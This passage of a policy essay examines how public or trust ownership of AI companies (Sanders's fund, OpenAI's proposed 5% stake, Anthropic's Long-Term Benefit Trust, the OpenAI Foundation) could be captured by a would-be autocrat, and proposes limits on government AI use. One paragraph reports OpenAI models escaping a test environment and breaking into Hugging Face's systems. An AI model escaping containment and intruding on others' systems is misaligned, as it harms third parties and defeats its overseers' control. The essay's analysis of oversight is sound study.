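|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | Can fill all seven when terms end | Can replace all seven at any time |
| Senate only | 4 | Can fill a majority when terms end | Can replace a majority at any time |
| House only | 3 | Can fill three if the Senate agrees | Can dismiss opponents and leave any allies in charge |
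| Neither | 0 | Must choose from opponents' lists | Can dismiss anyone who disobeys |

The last two rows show why the missing quorum matters. If three of the seven commissioners supported the president, he could dismiss two of the others and leave his allies with a three-to-two majority. The Senate could refuse to confirm replacements, but that would not restore the dismissed commissioners. Requiring five commissioners to agree before the fund votes would stop this, and would probably survive *Slaughter*. But the shares would go unvoted whenever five couldn't agree, which would return control to private owners.

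### A smaller stake with no published rules

A 5% stake would give a president much less to capture but also bring the public far less money. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half the shares implies that 5% of the same companies would be worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $100, before costs. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that such a fund either relies on hype about AI's future profits or would be far too small to cover the damage AI does.

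Nobody can tell how well the smaller stake would resist capture, because OpenAI and the White House have not said who would hold the shares, whether the shares would carry votes, who could sell them, or what the companies would get in return. Bessent's idea of children's accounts would spread the financial benefits widely, but someone would still have to decide how to vote the shares.

Without new rules, the government would most likely hold AI stakes the way the administration already holds its existing ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* describes those stakes as scattered mostly among departments whose heads the president can dismiss. A president could therefore dismiss the officials holding a 5% stake from the first day, but would have to win a court case to gain that much power over Sanders's commissioners.

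A small stake can also carry large powers, as the golden share in US Steel does. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government's investments in AI companies often give it the right to make certain decisions. A 5% stake with a veto over who runs OpenAI, or over changes to the rules its models follow, could be more useful to a would-be autocrat than a much larger stake without voting rights.

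The offer is also dangerous because it is voluntary. A company that donates 5% can ask for lighter regulation, a contract or protection from a rival in return, and the government can ask for something too. Under the Sanders bill, companies would have to hand over the shares, so they could not demand a favour for doing so. If a donation did involve such an exchange, the insurance that Zuckerman suspects the companies want would be part of a bargain that both sides had reason to keep private.

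A loyal majority on Sanders's commission would give an autocrat far more direct control of AI companies than a 5% stake would. But Sanders's bill would have to pass Congress in public, where opponents could demand staggered terms, a quorum and faster disclosure. The administration took its Intel stake without a new vote in Congress, and it might try to accept a donation from OpenAI the same way. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the terms it would accept before it gives up any shares, including who would vote the shares and what OpenAI expects in return.

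## Other ways to hold the stakes, and the ways around them

If a president can dismiss the commissioners in the Sanders bill at will, a better-drafted commission may not be enough. Other designs take shareholder votes away from the federal government, spread them among many owners, or give the public no shares at all. Each should be tested against the same president, one who appoints loyalists, dismisses opponents, changes the law, declares an emergency and threatens companies directly.

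### Shares that cannot vote

A government could take a share of AI companies' profits without taking control of the companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a public fund that has few or no votes in the companies and is kept separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would either take no board seats or give them to independent directors with a purely financial role. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, and the government would still buy AI through open tenders.

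A president who filled this fund with loyalists would control its income and could sell its shares. He could use the money for patronage, but the fund would not let him steer the companies unless Congress gave its shares voting rights.

The president might also create votes by selling non-voting shares. Anthropic has issued such shares, mostly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. They become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If a public fund held shares like these, loyalists could sell a large block to the president's friend, who would gain votes the public never had.

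Making the public's shares non-voting also gives the other shareholders a larger share of the vote. Suppose a founder owns 45 of a company's 100 shares, the public owns 20 and other investors own 35. If everyone votes, the founder needs an ally to win. If the public's shares can't vote, the founder has 45 of the remaining 80 votes, or 56%.

Kalash warns that a government may also hesitate to investigate a company it partly owns. Taking away the government's votes doesn't solve this, because lax regulation can raise the value of non-voting shares too.

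### Shares for every citizen

Congress could instead give the shares directly to the public. There would then be no board for a president to pack, and he would struggle to intimidate more than 300 million shareholders. But people may sell their shares. At the values Sanders's office assumes, 5% of the leading AI companies would be worth about $2,000 per American, and someone behind on rent might reasonably prefer the cash.

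Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying people's savings, and many sold their vouchers to factory managers and financiers for a few dollars, or gave them to investment funds that later collapsed. In a separate scheme in 1995, the government let a few bankers acquire some of the largest oil and metals companies in return for loans.

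A few people therefore owned much of Russian industry when Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, and he could deal with them one at a time. Police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, in 2003, and the state oil company Rosneft later acquired most of Yukos's assets. This gave other owners good reason to stay out of politics.

A ban on resale would prevent this, but people with a small holding they can't sell have little reason to study shareholder motions. Most would not vote, or would let a fund manager vote for them. If three fund managers cast the whole country's votes, a president would need to pressure only those three firms. Individual shares are better for distributing money than for exercising control.

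### Anthropic's trust

A purpose trust holds property to pursue a written aim rather than to enrich particular people. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* argues for putting AI under a variety of these trusts so that different priorities can coexist. It also argues that a large government stake is unlikely to produce good results given the present state of American democracy.

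Two leading AI companies already answer to similar bodies, although private individuals set them up and voters did not choose their members. One is Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company separates voting power from financial ownership.

| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|
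| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| The seven founders, through one joint share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | None from this share, but they also own ordinary shares |
| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| Business partners with non-voting shares | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Employees, through a special class | A few limited matters | None from this class |

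Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and its members have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it could elect only one of the company's five directors and was due to elect a majority later (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It can now elect four of seven (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, 2026).

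No president can appoint or dismiss the trustees. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. As with Hungary's foundations, this preserves the outlook of the first trustees, whom Anthropic's founders helped choose. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

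The trust's majority is also only four directors out of seven, so it loses control of the board if one of them disagrees or leaves. One of its four seats was vacant in October 2026. Under the charter in force early that month, the chief executive could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026).

A further check applies to one of the trust's four directors. If the trust chooses a new person for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let employees decide, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reported. The trust needs all four seats for a majority, so the check could stop captured trustees from installing a loyalist majority. But Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee, so the check could also help the founders resist honest trustees.

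The seven founders' joint share will lapse once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow anyone who bought up ordinary shares to take control. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's own share, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit, but those rules are broad and a new board majority would interpret them.

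Outsiders can't fully judge how secure the trust is. According to loops, its founding agreement was still private in early October and probably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

### OpenAI's foundation

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI's shares when the company restructured in October 2025. At the end of that year, the foundation's holdings, including rights to further shares, were worth $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest US charity, though it gave away only about $41 million in 2025.

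The foundation's control of OpenAI comes from a special class of stock, not from its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, notes that others can too. So if OpenAI gave the government 5% of its ordinary shares, the government would have no say in choosing directors unless the foundation agreed to change the rules.

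The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. When deciding on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits.

California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its special rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. The attorney general is elected and a president can't dismiss them, so this is a more independent check than most federal agencies could provide.

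OpenAI's history shows that a legally independent board can have much less independence in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its undisputed power to dismiss Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The foundation's record since the restructuring is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models and met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the company, so the committee's part-time members may depend on what managers tell them.

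In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had told the committee about earlier warning signs. If a committee struggles to learn about an accident, it would have even more trouble discovering a secret favour to a president.

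Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, but Kolter does not. In September the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote.

A president could still threaten the foundation's tax exemption, as Trump threatened Harvard's in 2025. Federal law forbids presidents from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, but the foundation would have to discover the request and prove it.

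### Several states or several countries

Congress could divide a public stake among state governments. State pension funds already own and vote shares, so most states would not have to build a new institution. Suppose the fifty states shared half of an AI company equally. If thirty were run by the president's allies and obeyed him, he would direct 30% of the votes, rather than the 50% he could direct if the federal government held the whole stake. The other twenty states could vote with private investors to stop him.

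This has the same strength as Canada's consent rule but also the same weakness, since governors of every party might trade their votes for a data centre. A president could also threaten to withhold a state's federal grants, although the state could sue.

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed open global investment, a model in which AI companies stay private and the host country regulates them, but people and governments everywhere can buy shares. Bostrom sees this as a double veto, because a major step would need the support of both the company and its host government, while a government-run project would need only the government's.

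Critics object that the model would reward founders and early investors who helped create the danger. Bostrom replies that governments could add higher taxes on the largest fortunes. A bigger problem for resisting an autocrat is that shares may bring no control. As Lichtenberg notes, Anthropic warns in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, and that applies to foreign governments too. An American president can also block foreign purchases on national security grounds.

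Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced AI together, with private companies as partners. Countries would join partly to get scarce AI chips. Belfield thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or large technology companies. But if the computers were in the United States, the allies could object to a president's orders but not stop them. They would have more power if the project could not run without data centres or chip-making machines in their own countries.

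### Taxes and a public AI model

The government could also avoid owning shares. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, support the senator's goals but would pursue each one separately. They would raise money through taxes, such as one on the energy data centres use, and influence the technology by having public institutions build an AI model that private companies must match or beat to win customers.

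They argue that owning shares would give the government a reason to help AI companies grow, even at the expense of workers and users. They say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and that public pension funds put returns ahead of steering the companies they own.

But taxes can create the same dependence. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, so it would have an interest in the industry even if it owned no shares. A tax on energy use is somewhat better, because the revenue doesn't rise with the companies' profits or share prices. Tax revenue would also normally go through the budget.

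Researchers at Swiss public institutions built a public model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer. Sanders and Schneier praise its openness but concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best private models. That limits its value to the public and to an autocrat. If an American agency built a model as good as the leading ones, a president might be able to give its managers orders without winning a shareholder vote. Independent universities would be safer hosts, although they often depend on federal research money.

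### The same attack on every design

| Design | Appoint loyalists and dismiss opponents | Change the law | Declare an emergency or threaten the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting fund | Gains the money and the power to sell | Congress could add votes | Executives must resist alone |
| Shares for citizens | No board to pack, but any managers who vote for citizens are exposed | Taking the shares back would anger millions | Scattered owners react slowly |
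| Private trust | No formal power over a few trustees, who may still yield to pressure | Congress could override the trust, and its owners could sue | Trustees can support a refusal, but can't shield the company |
| State funds | Works only where the president's allies govern | Harder if states own the shares outright | Hostile states can sue |
| Owners in many countries | No formal power | Congress could restrict foreign ownership | Foreign governments can retaliate |
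| Taxes and a public model | Loyalists could run the tax office, the regulators and perhaps the model | An ordinary majority is enough | Nothing added |

The designs differ greatly in how well they resist the first two kinds of attack. None offers much protection against the third, because a president who gives orders directly to the company doesn't need to capture its owners.

### How a president can direct a company without owning it

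The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the government might use these powers to claim so much computing capacity for its own project that nobody else could train an advanced model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the companies could no longer compete.

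Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The government's legal position under the act is strongest when it wants priority for something a company already sells. The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale.

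Suppose the Pentagon ordered an AI company to supply a model to help with domestic surveillance, and the company's terms forbade that use. The outcome would be hard to predict. The company could argue that its terms apply to every customer, and that a model retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government could answer that it was ordering an existing service, and that a supplier can't decide how the country defends itself.

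In 1952 President Harry Truman went further without a statute. He seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. The precedent is strongest against a president who claims emergency powers that Congress never gave him, and much weaker against one who can point to a law. A president can also declare a national emergency alone, and Congress would usually need two thirds of both houses to end it over his veto.

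Even without an emergency, a president can generally move government procurement from a company to a rival. He can also try to make others avoid the company. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws early in 2026. Anthropic's trust had no power to prevent this. The First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of what they say, but a company must show that its speech was the real reason.

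Export rules give the executive similar influence over sales abroad. The Commerce Department can require licences for advanced chips and some AI technology, then approve applications from friendly companies quickly and delay those from critics. Congress exempted many of these decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company would have fewer grounds to sue.

Classification can keep even a company's owners from learning about its work. The government can classify work that a company does for it, and a trustee without security clearance can't inspect that work. Courts rarely overrule a refusal to grant clearance. The government's power to classify research that a company paid for and carried out itself is much more doubtful, because the main rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls.

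A president might combine these powers in a crisis, when nobody has time to design safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over any centralised government project. The project could not train a new model or give its systems wider permissions without the board's approval, and staff would have protected ways to report dangers. Board members would still need protection from dismissal, which *Trump v. Slaughter* makes harder to provide.

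### Checks on what the government does with AI

Ownership rules may matter less than limits on the government's own use of AI. A would-be autocrat needs AI for tasks such as identifying protesters, prosecuting opponents or operating weapons. If one company refuses to help, he may find another that agrees. A law limiting government use would apply no matter which company supplied the model or who owned that company.

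Owners may not know how the government uses their company's AI. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about that use. A fund with half a company's shares could read its accounts and choose its directors without learning that a ministry was using the company's model to track journalists.

Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. If an official asked a model to list a protest's organisers and find reasons to arrest them, the log would preserve the request, and another AI system could automatically flag it to a court or a congressional committee. Forethought also proposes expanding the Government Accountability Office's capacity to audit secret uses of AI and letting national security whistleblowers take their concerns to Congress.

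Whether anyone acts on the warning depends on who receives it. A committee run by the president's party may ignore it, and an inspector the president can fire may never pass it on. Federal judges are harder to remove, and the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance already handles secret evidence. But a president who controls the computers could turn off the logging, so the court would need to notice when the records stopped arriving.

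The rules for military AI are weaker still. A Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and a later administration could withdraw it. Congress could write limits into its annual defence bill. Forethought suggests capping the amount of autonomous force that one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and restricting where weapons can operate. Seizing power used to require many people to cooperate, and these limits would partly restore that requirement.

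Another proposal is to train government AI systems to follow the law as well as instructions. That would help against plainly illegal instructions, but a leader who controls the legislature can legalize them first. Developers could also train a model to refuse to help undermine the constitutional order, even when the law allows it. They would then have to decide in advance what counts as undermining it, and a model that refused too often would be useless for legitimate work. Forethought accepts that some of its rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and that this would be a serious drawback if foreign rivals moved faster.

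Public ownership would still be useful even with good rules on government use, because those rules raise no money for the public and do nothing about a chief executive who misuses a model inside the company. A director might also see signs that a developer had built a secret loyalty into its systems, which logs of official requests would not show. An overseer can get some of this information without a vote on the company's board. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, for example, Kolter may attend board meetings and must receive everything the board learns about safety.

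Kalash adds that a public share in the profits could make AI companies more legitimate, because citizens would benefit from a technology that may disrupt their jobs and use their data. That could help an honest government win support for its restraints on the companies. But payments to the public could also make voters more forgiving of a company that helps a president spy on them, so this legitimacy is safest where someone outside the government can still see how officials use the models.
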